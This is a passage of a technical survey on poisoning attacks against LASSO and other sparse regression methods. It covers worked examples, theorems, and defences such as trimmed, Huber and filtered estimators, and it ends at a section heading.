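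The test shows that a defender who protects only the responses leaves the attacker an effective route through the features. It does not show that changing both does more harm for the same total budget, because the attacker who changed both had twice as much to use. The test also used only one random dataset. The feature edits were small on average. A budget of 5 across 1,500 feature values averages 0.003 per value, and the values have a standard deviation of 1. But a $p=1$ budget doesn't force the attacker to spread the changes, so a few values may have taken most of it.

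The gasoline data are closer to real use. They contain the octane ratings of 60 samples and the spectral intensity of each at 401 wavelengths, with neighbouring wavelengths highly correlated. The researchers trained LASSO on 80% of the samples and edited both responses and features, with a budget of 5 for each. They tried to suppress two important wavelengths, hold two others steady and promote the rest. The attack suppressed the two, and two wavelengths whose coefficients had been zero entered the model. On the test samples, R-squared, the share of the variation in octane that the model explains, fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

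In the climate test, the model predicted temperature in Brazil from six measurements at each of 403 ocean locations. It used sparse group LASSO, which can drop whole locations as well as single measurements. On the unpoisoned data, the most important location was in the Atlantic near the Brazilian coast. The attacker could change each entry by at most 0.2, and suppressed this location and promoted another. R-squared on test data fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Someone reading the coefficients would have drawn a false conclusion about which part of the ocean is linked to Brazil's temperature.

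Both real-data attacks damaged prediction as well as selection, so a defender with clean test data would have had some warning. In a further test, Li and colleagues used an array of 30 sensors to locate four signal sources among 50 possible directions. By editing only the measurements, the attacker hid one source and created a fake one, and they report that the edited measurements look like ordinary noise. However, the attacker could change each measurement by up to 1.5, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a defender who knows how noisy the sensors are could well notice.

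They tested no defence, and leave the question to future work.

### LASSO is already optimal against something similar

Twelve years earlier, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, had proved what looks like the opposite result. They suppose that an adversary may add a disturbance $\delta_j$ to each feature column, of length at most $c_j$, and ask which coefficients make the worst possible residual as small as possible. For any fixed $\beta$,

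$$\max_{\lVert\delta_j\rVert_2\le c_j}\big\lVert y-(X+\Delta)\beta\big\rVert_2=\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2+\sum_j c_j|\beta_j| ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_j$. The disturbance changes the vector of residuals by $\sum_j\beta_j\delta_j$, whose length cannot exceed $\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$. The adversary reaches this limit by pointing every column's disturbance along the current residuals, with signs chosen so that the effects add up.

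With all $c_j$ equal to $c$, the right-hand side is LASSO with the length of the residual vector in place of its square. Ordinary LASSO with weight $\lambda$ gives the same solution when $c=\lambda/(2\lVert\hat r\rVert_2)$, where $\hat r$ is the vector of residuals at that solution. So an analyst who runs LASSO is already guarding against changes to every column. Xu and colleagues show in a corollary that this protection still holds if the responses also change by a bounded amount, because that adds a constant to the worst-case residual and leaves the best coefficients unchanged.

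The equality holds for one fixed $\beta$. It limits how badly the chosen coefficients can fit any table within the budget, including the honest one, but it does not compare them with the coefficients LASSO would have chosen on the honest table. Li and colleagues' attack exploits this gap, because the analyst fits the model after the edit.

A table with two rows shows the difference. In row 1, feature A is 1, feature B is 0.99 and the response is 10. In row 2, both features are 0 and the response is 1. With $c=0.1$, this form of LASSO gives A a coefficient of 9.90 and drops B, because A achieves the same fit with a smaller coefficient. The attacker then changes A in row 1 from 1 to 0.98, well within the disturbance the analyst allowed for. LASSO now drops A and gives B a coefficient of 10.00. The worst-case residual rises only from 1.995 to 2.005, as the theorem leads one to expect, but the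 selected set changes completely. If the true coefficients are (10, 0), the coefficient error rises from 0.1 to 14.1.

Xu and colleagues also use robustness to explain why LASSO selects few features. In their account, a feature gets no weight if some allowed disturbance would make it irrelevant. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook that restates the equivalence, concludes that the best strategy under attack is to rely only on the most stable features. The list of selected features can still be unstable. In the two-row example, LASSO chose A on one table and B on another that differs by 0.02 in one cell.

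The guarantee also depends on how the adversary's budget is defined. LASSO's penalty matches a separate limit on each column. If the adversary has one limit on the sum of squared changes over the whole table, as in the $p=2$ budget of Li and colleagues, the matching penalty is the length of the coefficient vector, $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$, which is related to the ridge penalty and doesn't select features. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) interprets the elastic net as a mixture, with one penalty weight for disturbances to separate columns and the other for disturbances to the whole table.

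### Why sparse methods cannot be uniformly stable

A learning method is uniformly stable if removing any one row from any training set of $n$ rows changes the error on any new point by at most some $\kappa_n$ that shrinks as $n$ grows. Ridge has this property, with $\kappa_n$ proportional to $1/n$. In the same 2008 paper, Xu and colleagues prove that LASSO does not, and that its bound is nearly the worst possible.

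Their proof duplicates the features. Suppose feature B is an exact copy of feature A in 100 rows, and an extra row has A = 0, B = 20 and a response of 0. With the extra row included, LASSO puts the whole coefficient on A, because using B would predict that row badly. Without the extra row, A and B are tied, so a solution that puts the whole coefficient on B is equally good. If the coefficient is 3, switching to that solution changes the prediction for a new point with A = 0 and B = 20 from 0 to 60. The same can happen with a million rows instead of 100, because A and B are still tied.

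Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) extend this beyond LASSO in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, showing that no sparse algorithm can be uniformly stable. Ridge, for example, is stable and therefore not sparse. This is consistent with LASSO's robustness, which concerns how one set of coefficients fits the training table, whereas stability compares two fits at any new point.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but a defender may be in a much better position on a particular one. The theorem covers all possible training sets, including ones with duplicated columns, and it concerns predictions rather than which features are selected. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) proves that the LASSO solution changes only a little under small changes to the feature matrix if every nonzero coefficient is well away from zero and every unused feature is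 far from entering the model. The result also requires some conditions on the correlations between features.

An analyst can check such a margin. In the two-row example, LASSO leaves out a feature as long as the absolute product of its column with the residuals, divided by the length of the residuals, is at most 0.1. B's value on the honest data was 0.099, 1% below the threshold, so the analyst should have seen that the choice of A over B was fragile. If the data may already be poisoned, though, an attacker could have created a wide margin.

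### Discarding rows does not help

Removing the worst rows helps only if clean ones remain. If the attacker has edited all 30 rows slightly, removing three still leaves 27 edited ones. The three that look worst may be those with the most natural noise, in which case the analyst has also thrown away good information.

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, prove a precise version of this for changes to the responses. They fix the features, with at least as many rows as features, and let an adversary move the responses by a root-mean-square amount of up to $\varepsilon$ per row. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest worst-case prediction error that any method can achieve is

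$$\left(\varepsilon+\sigma\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2,$$

where the error is the mean squared gap between the fitted and the true expected responses. Ordinary least squares achieves it exactly, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. No trimming rule can do better in the worst case, even though a single wild response can ruin least squares.

With 100 rows, four features, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error is $0.2^2=0.04$ without an attack and $0.3^2=0.09$ under the worst attack. The adversary finds the error that least squares would have made anyway and enlarges it by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 before squaring. Adding rows reduces the second term in the formula but not the first, so the error under the worst attack never falls below 0.01.

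The theorem does not cover edited features or sparse models. For coefficient error, it shows only that least squares is within a constant factor of the best possible. Even the best possible error can be large when features are nearly collinear, because small edits to the responses then change the coefficients a lot.

Small errors in every row also arise without an attacker. Chao and Dobriban mention hospitals with different imaging techniques, and *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) gives the example of sensors with different calibration errors. That paper notes that the standard model of a few arbitrary outliers leaves out such dense, local changes, and it combines the two kinds of corruption. Its results are for estimating a mean, a simpler problem than regression.

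### A selector that allows for errors in every cell

The closest thing to a defence that protects feature selection is *Sparse recovery under matrix uncertainty* (Rosenbaum and Tsybakov, 2010), which predates the attack and addresses measurement error, missing data and noisy financial returns. Rosenbaum and Tsybakov assume that every cell of the observed table $X$ may be wrong by up to $\delta$. They found that LASSO is then "extremely unstable" at recovering the support, even when the errors are very small, although its predictions usually remain satisfactory.

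The trouble is that the true coefficients may no longer satisfy the conditions that a LASSO solution has to meet on the observed data. Their matrix uncertainty selector, or MU-selector, loosens those conditions by as much as the errors could require:

$$\min_\beta\lVert\beta\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left\lVert\frac1n X^\top(y-X\beta)\right\rVert_\infty\le(1+\delta)\,\delta\,\lVert\beta\rVert_1+\varepsilon .$$

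In this formula $\varepsilon$ allows for noise in the responses and limits the average product of that noise with any column. The slack grows with $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ because an error in a feature does more harm when that feature has a large coefficient.

The proofs hold for any fixed errors within these limits, whatever their source, so they cover an attacker who has seen everything and edits responses and features together. If the features are nearly uncorrelated, setting the small coefficients to zero then recovers the exact support and the signs of the coefficients.

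The conditions are severe. If the honest features have mean square 1 and the support has $k$ features, every pairwise correlation must be below $1/(3\alpha k)$ for some $\alpha>1$. The smallest nonzero coefficient must exceed

$$\frac{3\alpha+1}{3(\alpha-1)}\Big(2\varepsilon+2(2+\delta)\,\delta\,a\Big),$$

where $a$ is an upper limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients. The synthetic table of Li and colleagues had $k=10$, which calls for correlations below 1/30 at the very most. With 30 random rows, a typical correlation is about 0.18, so the theorem would say nothing about their table.

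The second condition is demanding even when there are enough rows to meet the first. Suppose $\alpha=2$, $a=8$, which is about right for ten standard normal coefficients, and the errors are at most 0.01 per cell. With no noise in the responses, the threshold is 0.75, and more than half of such coefficients would be smaller in magnitude. If the attacker also moves each response by up to 0.01, the threshold rises to about 0.80. The defender also has to know limits on both kinds of error in advance. *Improved Matrix Uncertainty Selector* (Rosenbaum and Tsybakov, 2011) presents a later, more accurate version, but it assumes that the errors are random and average out to zero, and an attacker has no reason to choose errors like that.

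### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made more progress on prediction than on selection. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a model that learns tasks one after another while an attacker makes bounded changes to the data in many of them. For such pervasive poisoning, it proposes redesigning the penalty to damp most strongly the direction to which the fit is most sensitive, because the attacker does the most damage by concentrating changes there. Ridge similarly damps directions in which the features hardly vary, but the redesigned penalty adapts the damping to the attack. The analysis covers linear models and aims for low prediction error rather than a stable list of features.

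Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the existing defences they tested failed when many rows were slightly false, and in some cases left the model worse than no defence would have. Their method, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a variance for each prediction as well as a value, and rejects rows according to where they fall within that variance. It does not require the contamination fraction, and it outperformed earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many false rows. But because it works by rejecting rows, it needs clean ones to keep. They developed it for ridge regression and judged it by prediction error.

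The adversarial training of Huang and colleagues is designed for feature selection. Like the LASSO theorem, it prepares the model for the worst small disturbance, but it bounds the disturbance to each row separately, whereas the theorem bounds the disturbance to each column. As a result, the training steers the network towards dropping features whose contribution changes easily. Both protect against disturbances to the data that the analyst already has, which an attacker may have edited.

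*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting several stable models instead of a single list of features, and noting which features can substitute for one another. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are nearly interchangeable, and so are $X_3$ and $X_4$, the analyst would report four models, each containing one feature from each pair. An attacker who switches LASSO from $X_1$ to $X_2$ would then gain little, because the report already names both. The proposal deals with ordinary sampling uncertainty, not poisoning, and an attacker with a larger budget might still promote a feature that cannot substitute for any other.

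## Defences built for false responses, and how one false row defeats them

Most work on robust regression deals with a limited number of false rows, not with small edits to every row. Many methods also assume that only the responses contain errors. Some of these methods have strong proven guarantees under that assumption, but a single row whose features are also false can defeat them.

### Losses that grow more slowly

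Least squares is fragile because it squares the residuals, so a residual of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a residual of 1. Least absolute deviation, or median regression, minimises the absolute loss $\sum_i |y_i-x_i^\top\beta|$ instead, which makes a residual of 10 count only ten times as much.

For a line through the origin, the fitted slope is the weighted median of the ratios $y/x$, where each row has weight $|x|$. At most half of the total weight lies on either side of this median. In the five-point example, the row (0,0) has no weight, and the other three honest rows each have a ratio of 1 and a combined weight of 4. Changing the last response from 2 to -2 gives that row a ratio of -1 and a weight of 2, so the slope stays at 1. Even a response of -1,000,000 would not change the slope, because the weight depends only on the feature. But if the attacker replaces the whole row with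 (20,-20), its weight is 20 and the slope becomes -1. The false row determines the slope once its feature value exceeds 4.

Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is a compromise between the two:

$$\ell_\gamma(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le\gamma,\\ \gamma|r|-\gamma^2/2 & \text{if } |r|>\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Huber loss treats residuals smaller than a threshold $\gamma$ as least squares does and larger ones as absolute loss does. With $\gamma=1$, changing the last response to -2 gives a slope of 0.67, compared with 0.2 for least squares, and a more extreme response does no further harm. As Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020) explain in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, the analyst has to match $\gamma$ to the size of the noise, whereas absolute loss has no parameter to tune.

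Adding the LASSO penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ to either loss gives a method that also selects features. The version with absolute loss is called LAD-LASSO.

### An error term for every response

Another approach is to estimate the attacker's errors along with the coefficients. Give each response its own error $z_i$, and penalise the errors so that most of them are zero:

$$\min_{\beta,z}\;\frac12\sum_i\left(y_i-x_i^\top\beta-z_i\right)^2+\gamma\sum_i|z_i|+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| .$$

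Chen and colleagues point out that this method is equivalent to Huber loss with a LASSO penalty. For fixed $\beta$, if a row has residual $r$, the best $z$ for that row minimises $(r-z)^2/2+\gamma|z|$, which is the LASSO problem for a single coefficient. If $|r|\le\gamma$, then $z=0$ and the minimum is $r^2/2$. Otherwise $z$ is $r$ moved towards zero by $\gamma$. The remaining residual then has size $\gamma$, so the minimum is $\gamma^2/2+\gamma(|r|-\gamma)=\gamma|r|-\gamma^2/2$. These two minimum values are the two branches of Huber loss.

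The error terms have the advantage of showing which rows look false. In the five-point example with a last response of -2, the estimated error is -2.33 for that row and zero for the others. The penalty has shrunk the estimate from the true error of -4, so the slope is 0.67 instead of 1.

Katayama and Fujisawa (2015), in *Sparse and Robust Linear Regression*, also try penalties that shrink large errors less. They prove that, under some conditions, their algorithm recovers the true support with probability tending to one when the outliers are in the responses.

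### Fitting, dropping and refitting

In 1805, Adrien-Marie Legendre advised readers of his account of least squares to reject equations with errors too large to be admissible and to fit again without them. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, turn this into an algorithm called TORRENT:

1. Fit least squares to all the rows.
2. Compute every row's residual, including those of rows dropped earlier.
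3. Keep a fixed share $1-\beta$ of the rows, those with the smallest residuals. (Here $\beta$ is a number the analyst chooses, at least as large as the contamination fraction.)
4. Refit on the rows kept, and repeat from step 2 until the residuals on those rows are small enough.

Suppose TORRENT may drop one of the five rows. If the false row is (2,-2), the first fit has slope 0.2 and the false row has the largest residual, so TORRENT drops it and the second fit has slope 1. If the false row is (20,-20) instead, the first fit has slope -0.97 and TORRENT drops the honest row (-2,-2). The next fit has slope -0.99, and (-2,-2) still has the largest residual, so TORRENT keeps excluding it and the slope stays at -0.99.

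| Last row | Least squares | Absolute loss | Huber loss, $\gamma=1$ | TORRENT, dropping one row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, -2) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (2, -1,000,000) | about -200,000 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (20, -20) | -0.97 | -1 | -0.99 | -0.99 |

*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) describes the general case of this trap. TORRENT stops making progress whenever refitting on the rows it kept gives the same coefficients it used to choose them.

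Bhatia and colleagues prove that TORRENT recovers the true coefficients exactly if only the responses are false and there is no other noise. This holds even if the attacker sees the features and the true coefficients before choosing which responses to change and by how much. The main condition is that no small group of rows carries too much of the variation in the features, and the row (20,-20) violates it badly. Normally distributed features satisfy it with high probability if there are enough rows and $\beta$ is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. If there is also ordinary noise, they prove that the error is at most a multiple of the noise level, but this bound does not shrink as the number of rows grows.

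A sparse version, TORRENT-HD, limits each fit to a chosen number of features and has the same 1/65 guarantee. The chosen number must be at least 32 in the theorem, even if the support is smaller, so the analyst has to discard the near-zero coefficients afterwards to recover the support.

In simulations, TORRENT-HD recovered the coefficients with up to 70% of the responses false. That share is far above 1/65, but the false responses were in randomly chosen rows and had random errors. *A Bayesian Robust Regression Method for Corrupted Data Reconstruction* (2022) tests more deliberate attacks. TORRENT performed well when the attacker corrupted the high-leverage rows, but poorly under an attack that adapted to the data. Two Bayesian variants of hard thresholding, TRIP and BRHT, performed well under both attacks.

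### What the attacker sees before choosing the errors

No method can defend against an attacker who sees the data and controls half of the responses. Bhatia and colleagues explain that such an attacker can make half of the rows fit a different set of coefficients perfectly, and no one can then tell from the data which half is genuine.

An attacker who chooses the errors without seeing the features is much weaker. Because the errors are unrelated to the features, they push each coefficient up about as often as down, and their effects cancel as the number of rows grows. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) notes that Huber loss can then approach the true coefficients even when nearly all rows are contaminated. But a poisoner who can read the table before editing it has no reason to ignore the features when choosing errors.

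*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases for independent normal features. The table shows the smallest coefficient error that any method can guarantee, up to constants and, in one case, a logarithmic factor. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination fraction. The last column uses $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 rows per feature.

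| What is false | Best possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, with errors unrelated to the features | $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}\,/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 0.011 |
| Responses of random rows, chosen after seeing the features | $\sigma\big(\sqrt{p/n}+\varepsilon/\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon^2/p+e)}\big)$ | 0.056 |
| Responses of rows that the attacker picks | $\sigma\big(\sqrt{p/n}+\varepsilon\big)$ | 0.11 |
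| Responses and features of random rows | $\sigma\big(\sqrt{p/n}+\varepsilon\big)$ | 0.11 |

The second line is their new result, and it corrects an earlier paper that had claimed a worse limit. Their estimator relies on rows with large feature values. If the features are clean, an error of 2 in the response distorts the slope by 2 at $x=1$ but by only 0.2 at $x=10$, so extreme rows give the most reliable estimates of the slope. The gain is probably not achievable in practice. The estimator has to search every direction in the feature space, and they give formal evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon$. Absolute loss already achieves that rate and is easy to compute.

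Dalalyan and Thompson (2019) prove a similar result for sparse models in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*. When an attacker falsifies responses and the features are normally distributed, Huber loss with a LASSO penalty has a coefficient error of order $\sqrt{k/n}+\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

The table also shows that accurate regression is still possible with false features. The best possible error in the last line is no worse than when the attacker picks the rows and falsifies only their responses. But absolute loss no longer achieves that error. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the error of absolute loss is unbounded in this setting, even with a single feature.

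### One row is enough

Chen and colleagues prove that this failure extends to feature selection and to a broad class of methods. They consider any method that solves

$$\min_\beta\; f(y-X\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\beta)\le R,$$

where $f$ and $h$ are convex. They assume that $f$ grows without limit when any nonzero set of residuals is scaled up, and that setting some residuals to zero never increases $f$. They also assume that $h$ stays the same when coefficients trade places. Squared, absolute and Huber loss all qualify, as do the ridge, LASSO and elastic-net penalties. Finally, $R$ must be at least $h(\beta^*)$, or the method would rule out the true coefficients from the start.

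The theorem states that an attacker who controls one row can choose it so that, for every such $R$, the solution has the wrong support. The proof is short:

1. The attacker picks as many irrelevant features as there are features in the support, and moves the true coefficients onto them. These decoy coefficients satisfy the constraint because $h$ does not depend on the order.
2. In the false row, every feature in the support is 0 and the decoy features have large values. The response is exactly what the decoy coefficients predict.
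3. The decoy coefficients fit the false row perfectly. They fit the honest rows badly, but their total loss is some fixed number $C$, however large the values in the false row are.
4. Coefficients that use only the true support predict 0 for the false row, so its residual is the whole response. By scaling up the row, the attacker can push their loss above $C$.
5. The decoy coefficients therefore beat every candidate with the right support, and the method's solution must include at least one irrelevant feature.

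An example with two features shows how large the false row has to be. Suppose A and B are each 1 or -1 in 100 honest rows, with all four combinations equally common, and the response equals A. The analyst minimises absolute loss subject to $|\beta_A|+|\beta_B|\le1$. The attacker adds one row with A = 0, B = $M$ and a response of $M$. The true coefficients (1, 0) have a total loss of $M$, all from the false row. The decoy (0, 1) fits the false row perfectly but has a total loss of 100, because half of the honest rows have a residual of 2. The method therefore recovers the true coefficients exactly if $M$ is below 100, but selects the wrong feature, B, if $M$ is above 100.

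The true features do not always drop out. With squared loss, a looser limit of $|\beta_A|+|\beta_B|\le2$ and a very large $M$, the solution is close to (1, 1), which adds the irrelevant feature but keeps the true one.

Coefficient error is also unbounded. Replacing the last of the five points with $(20,-20{,}000)$ changes the slope fitted with absolute loss to -1,000. In *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis*, Yang, Lozano and Aravkin (2017) therefore describe absolute and Huber loss as having a breakdown point of zero, meaning they tolerate no fixed fraction of such rows. Yang and colleagues use this to argue for trimmed losses, which fall outside the theorem because they are not convex.

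### Capping the features

The proof works only if the attacker can make a row's values arbitrarily large. In the two-feature table, an analyst who knows that honest values lie between -1 and 1 can clip all values to that range. Suppose the fit moves from (1, 0) to other coefficients, and the larger of the two changes is $d$. The loss on the honest rows rises by $100d$. Each false row with clipped features can offset at most $2d$ of this rise, whatever its response. Fewer than 50 false rows therefore cannot change the result, so absolute loss tolerates 49 false rows out of 149, or 33%.

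Down-weighting has the same effect. If the analyst multiplies each row's absolute loss by the smaller of 1 and $2/|x|$, the row (20,-20) in the five-point example counts as 2 instead of 20, and the slope returns to 1.

The protection weakens as features are added, because false rows can all point in the same direction while honest rows are spread across many directions. Suppose there are 16 independent features with values of 1 or -1, and every false row has a 1 in every cell. Raising every coefficient by 0.1 changes the prediction for a false row by 1.6, but for a typical honest row by only about 0.4. Each false row can then influence the fit roughly as much as four honest ones, although no single cell looks unusual. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 4,000 features, shrinking the largest cells or discarding the rows that held most of them did little to help a Huber-type method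 recover the support.

Ordinary leverage scores do not solve this problem, because similar false rows can lower one another's scores. In a table of 200 rows and 10 features, the average leverage is 0.05. If ten of the rows are identical, each has a leverage of at most 0.1, however extreme its values. A rule that flags rows with more than twice the average leverage would miss all ten.

### Filtering rows by direction

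Rows that point the same way do leave a trace, because they increase the variance of the features in that direction. If 10% of the rows in the 16-feature table have a 1 in every cell, the average squared value along that direction is $0.9\times1+0.1\times16=2.5$, compared with 1 for honest data.

Pensia and colleagues use this to filter the features before running an ordinary robust regression. Their filter finds the direction with the most variance and removes rows at random, with a higher chance of removing those far out along it. It repeats this until no direction has much more variance than it should. They then apply Huber loss, absolute loss or trimmed squares to the remaining rows. The attacker may see all the data and replace both the features and the responses in up to a small constant fraction of rows.

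For Huber loss after filtering, the part of the coefficient error due to the attacker depends on what the analyst can assume about the honest features. At 1% contamination, and leaving out constants and the noise level, it is

- $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\approx0.021$ for normal features whose variances and correlations the analyst knows;
- $\varepsilon^{3/4}\approx0.032$ if the analyst knows these but can assume only that the fourth moments are bounded, which allows more extreme values;
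- $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.1$ if the analyst knows only rough limits on the variances and correlations.

The filter therefore limits damage that would otherwise be unlimited, without replacing Huber loss. The one-row theorem does not apply because the filter runs on the rows before the convex fit begins. But the defender must know an upper limit on the contamination fraction. The filter also removes honest rows with extreme features, which Diakonikolas and colleagues found to be the most informative rows when the features are clean.

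*Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) tests the combination on tables with 200 rows and 40 features. Ten rows have a 10 in every feature and a response of 200, and ten more have only the false response. Over 50,000 repetitions, filtering substantially reduced the error of Huber regression. An estimator that leaves out the most extreme losses did better than Huber regression. However, if honest features have a variance of about 1, the rows with false features are ten times as long as a typical honest row. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose less conspicuous values.

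### Weighted Huber regression for sparse models

The guarantees of Pensia and colleagues require more rows than features, so they do not cover many of the tables people use LASSO on. Takeyuki Sasai and Hironori Fujisawa have worked towards guarantees for sparse models. *Adversarial Robust Weighted Huber Regression* (2021) covers false features and responses in models without sparsity. *Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients* (2022) covers sparse models whose features have no extreme values, and *Sparse Linear Regression when Noises and Covariates are Heavy-Tailed and Contaminated by Outliers* (2024) allows more extreme values.

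The 2024 method combines the remedies described above. It first clips every feature value at $(n/\log(p/\delta))^{1/4}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $n=10{,}000$ rows, $p=1{,}000$ features and $\delta=0.05$, the clipping point is about 5.6 for features with a variance of at most 1. It then chooses row weights that keep the weighted variance small in every direction that involves few features. Finally, it multiplies each row by its weight and fits a regression with Huber loss and a LASSO penalty.

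The resulting coefficient error is of order $\sqrt{k\log(p/\delta)/n}+\sqrt\varepsilon$. At 1% contamination the second term is 0.1, compared with 0.01 when only the responses are false and the features are normally distributed. When the true nonzero coefficients are large enough, dropping the small estimates recovers the support, so the method can in principle protect feature selection against joint corruption. But the number of rows it needs is proportional to $k^2$, rather than to $k$ as for LASSO on clean data.

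The proof also guarantees little in practice, because even with the smallest constants the theorem allows, it applies only if fewer than one row in about 27 billion is false. Constants this large usually come from the method of proof and are a poor guide to how an algorithm behaves, but Sasai and Fujisawa report no experiments that would show how many false rows their algorithm tolerates. They acknowledge that a rival gradient-based method needs much less computation and has been tested extensively, although its error bound is worse.

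### False readings in a time series

When a time-series model predicts tomorrow's readings from today's, each reading is a response in one row and a feature in the next, so an attacker who falsifies one reading corrupts both rows. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) addresses this by combining a sparse error term with a filter that removes any pair of consecutive readings containing a very large value.

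Their error bound has a term of order $\sqrt{q\varepsilon}$, where $q$ is the number of quantities measured at each time. For ten quantities and 1% false readings, this is about 0.32 before constants and logarithmic factors. The false values may depend on the honest data, but the proof assumes that the attacker chose when to insert them without looking at the series, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who waits for the most damaging moment.

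## Sparse least trimmed squares and its breakdown point

One false row can defeat any method covered by the one-row theorem, because a convex loss keeps growing with the residual. Least trimmed squares (LTS), which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, is not convex. It adds up only the $h$ smallest squared residuals and ignores the rest. It doesn't select features, however, and it fails when there are more features than kept rows. Alfons and colleagues removed both limits by adding the LASSO penalty:

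$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\;\sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}(\beta)+h\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| ,$$

where $r^2_{(1)}\le r^2_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the squared residuals in increasing order. The analyst chooses $h$ as a cautious guess at the number of honest rows. Alfons and colleagues keep about 75% of the rows, and keeping all of them gives ordinary LASSO.

### Refitting from many starts

Solving this problem amounts to finding the set of $h$ rows whose LASSO fit has the lowest penalised error. With 100 rows and $h=75$ there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ such sets, so the algorithm improves one set step by step:

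1. Fit LASSO to the current $h$ rows.
2. Compute the residuals of all $n$ rows under that fit.
3. Make the $h$ rows with the smallest squared residuals the new set, and return to step 1.

TORRENT uses the same step with least squares, as does TRIM, a defence designed specifically against poisoning. Neither choosing the rows with the smallest residuals at the current coefficients nor refitting can increase the objective, so the procedure stops after finitely many steps, though possibly at a local minimum. TORRENT reached one when its slope settled at -0.99 on the five points with the false row (20,-20).

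Sparse LTS reduces this risk by starting 500 times. Each start fits LASSO to three random rows and takes the $h$ rows that this fit predicts best. The algorithm refits twice from every start, keeps the ten results with the lowest objective, and refits those until they stop changing. Each start uses only three rows because a small set is more likely to be clean. If 25% of the rows are false, three random rows are all clean about 42% of the time, while 75 random rows out of 100 almost never are. A clean start can still lead to a poor fit, since three rows contain little information about thousands of features.

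In the five-point example with $h=4$ and no penalty, there are ten possible starts. Four of them avoid the false row and immediately give a slope of 1, which fits the four honest rows perfectly, so the objective is 0. The other six end at a slope of -0.99 with an objective of 7.96. The algorithm picks the fit with the lowest objective, so it recovers the slope of 1. With $\lambda=0.3$, the penalty would shrink the slope to 0.9, but the method would still drop the false row.

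If fewer than 25% of the rows are false, trimming a quarter of the rows discards honest data. A reweighting step recovers most of it. The algorithm estimates the noise level from the kept rows, correcting for their having the smallest residuals. It then flags every row whose residual is more than 2.24 standard deviations from the average and reruns LASSO on all the unflagged rows. If the noise is normally distributed, this cutoff flags about 2.5% of the honest rows.

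LASSO users normally centre and rescale the features first, which would let false rows distort the means and standard deviations. Alfons and colleagues therefore recompute both for every fit, using only the rows in that fit.

### Why the coefficients stay bounded

The breakdown point of sparse LTS is $(n-h+1)/n$, or 26% for 100 rows and $h=75$. The proof compares the fitted coefficients with all-zero ones.

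Suppose the attacker replaces at most $n-h$ rows, so that at least $h$ honest rows remain. Let $M$ be the largest absolute response in the honest data. If every coefficient is zero, the residuals are simply the responses, and the $h$ smallest squared responses add up to at most $hM^2$. The fitted coefficients minimise the objective, so theirs cannot be higher. Their penalty is only one part of that objective, which gives

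$$h\lambda\sum_j|\hat\beta_j|\;\le\;hM^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j|\hat\beta_j|\le\frac{M^2}{\lambda}.$$

Nothing on the right depends on the false rows, and the number of features does not matter either.

With one more false row, every set of $h$ rows contains at least one false row. The attacker gives each false row the value $\tau$ in the first feature, 0 in the others and a response of $\gamma\tau$. A coefficient of $\gamma$ on the first feature fits these rows exactly, so the objective at that coefficient does not depend on $\tau$. Any clearly smaller coefficient leaves a residual that grows with $\tau$, so the attacker can rule it out by making $\tau$ large enough. The attacker can choose any $\gamma$, and can therefore make the estimate arbitrarily large.

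The proof requires the global minimum, but the algorithm may return a local one. If the false row in the five-point example is $(20,-20{,}000)$, a search that starts with that row included ends near a slope of -1,000. An analyst can compare the objective at the returned coefficients with the objective at all-zero coefficients. If the returned coefficients give a value no higher than the zero coefficients do, the bound holds even if the search missed the global minimum.

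### What the bound leaves open

The bound can be very loose. If the largest clean response is 10 and $\lambda=0.1$, the absolute values of the coefficients can sum to as much as 1,000. Raising $\lambda$ tightens the bound but also shrinks the coefficients towards zero. In the limit, they are all zero and the estimate cannot break down.

The bound doesn't guarantee correct feature selection either, because an attacker can move a coefficient from a true feature to an irrelevant one without changing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

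### When exhaustive search picks the wrong features

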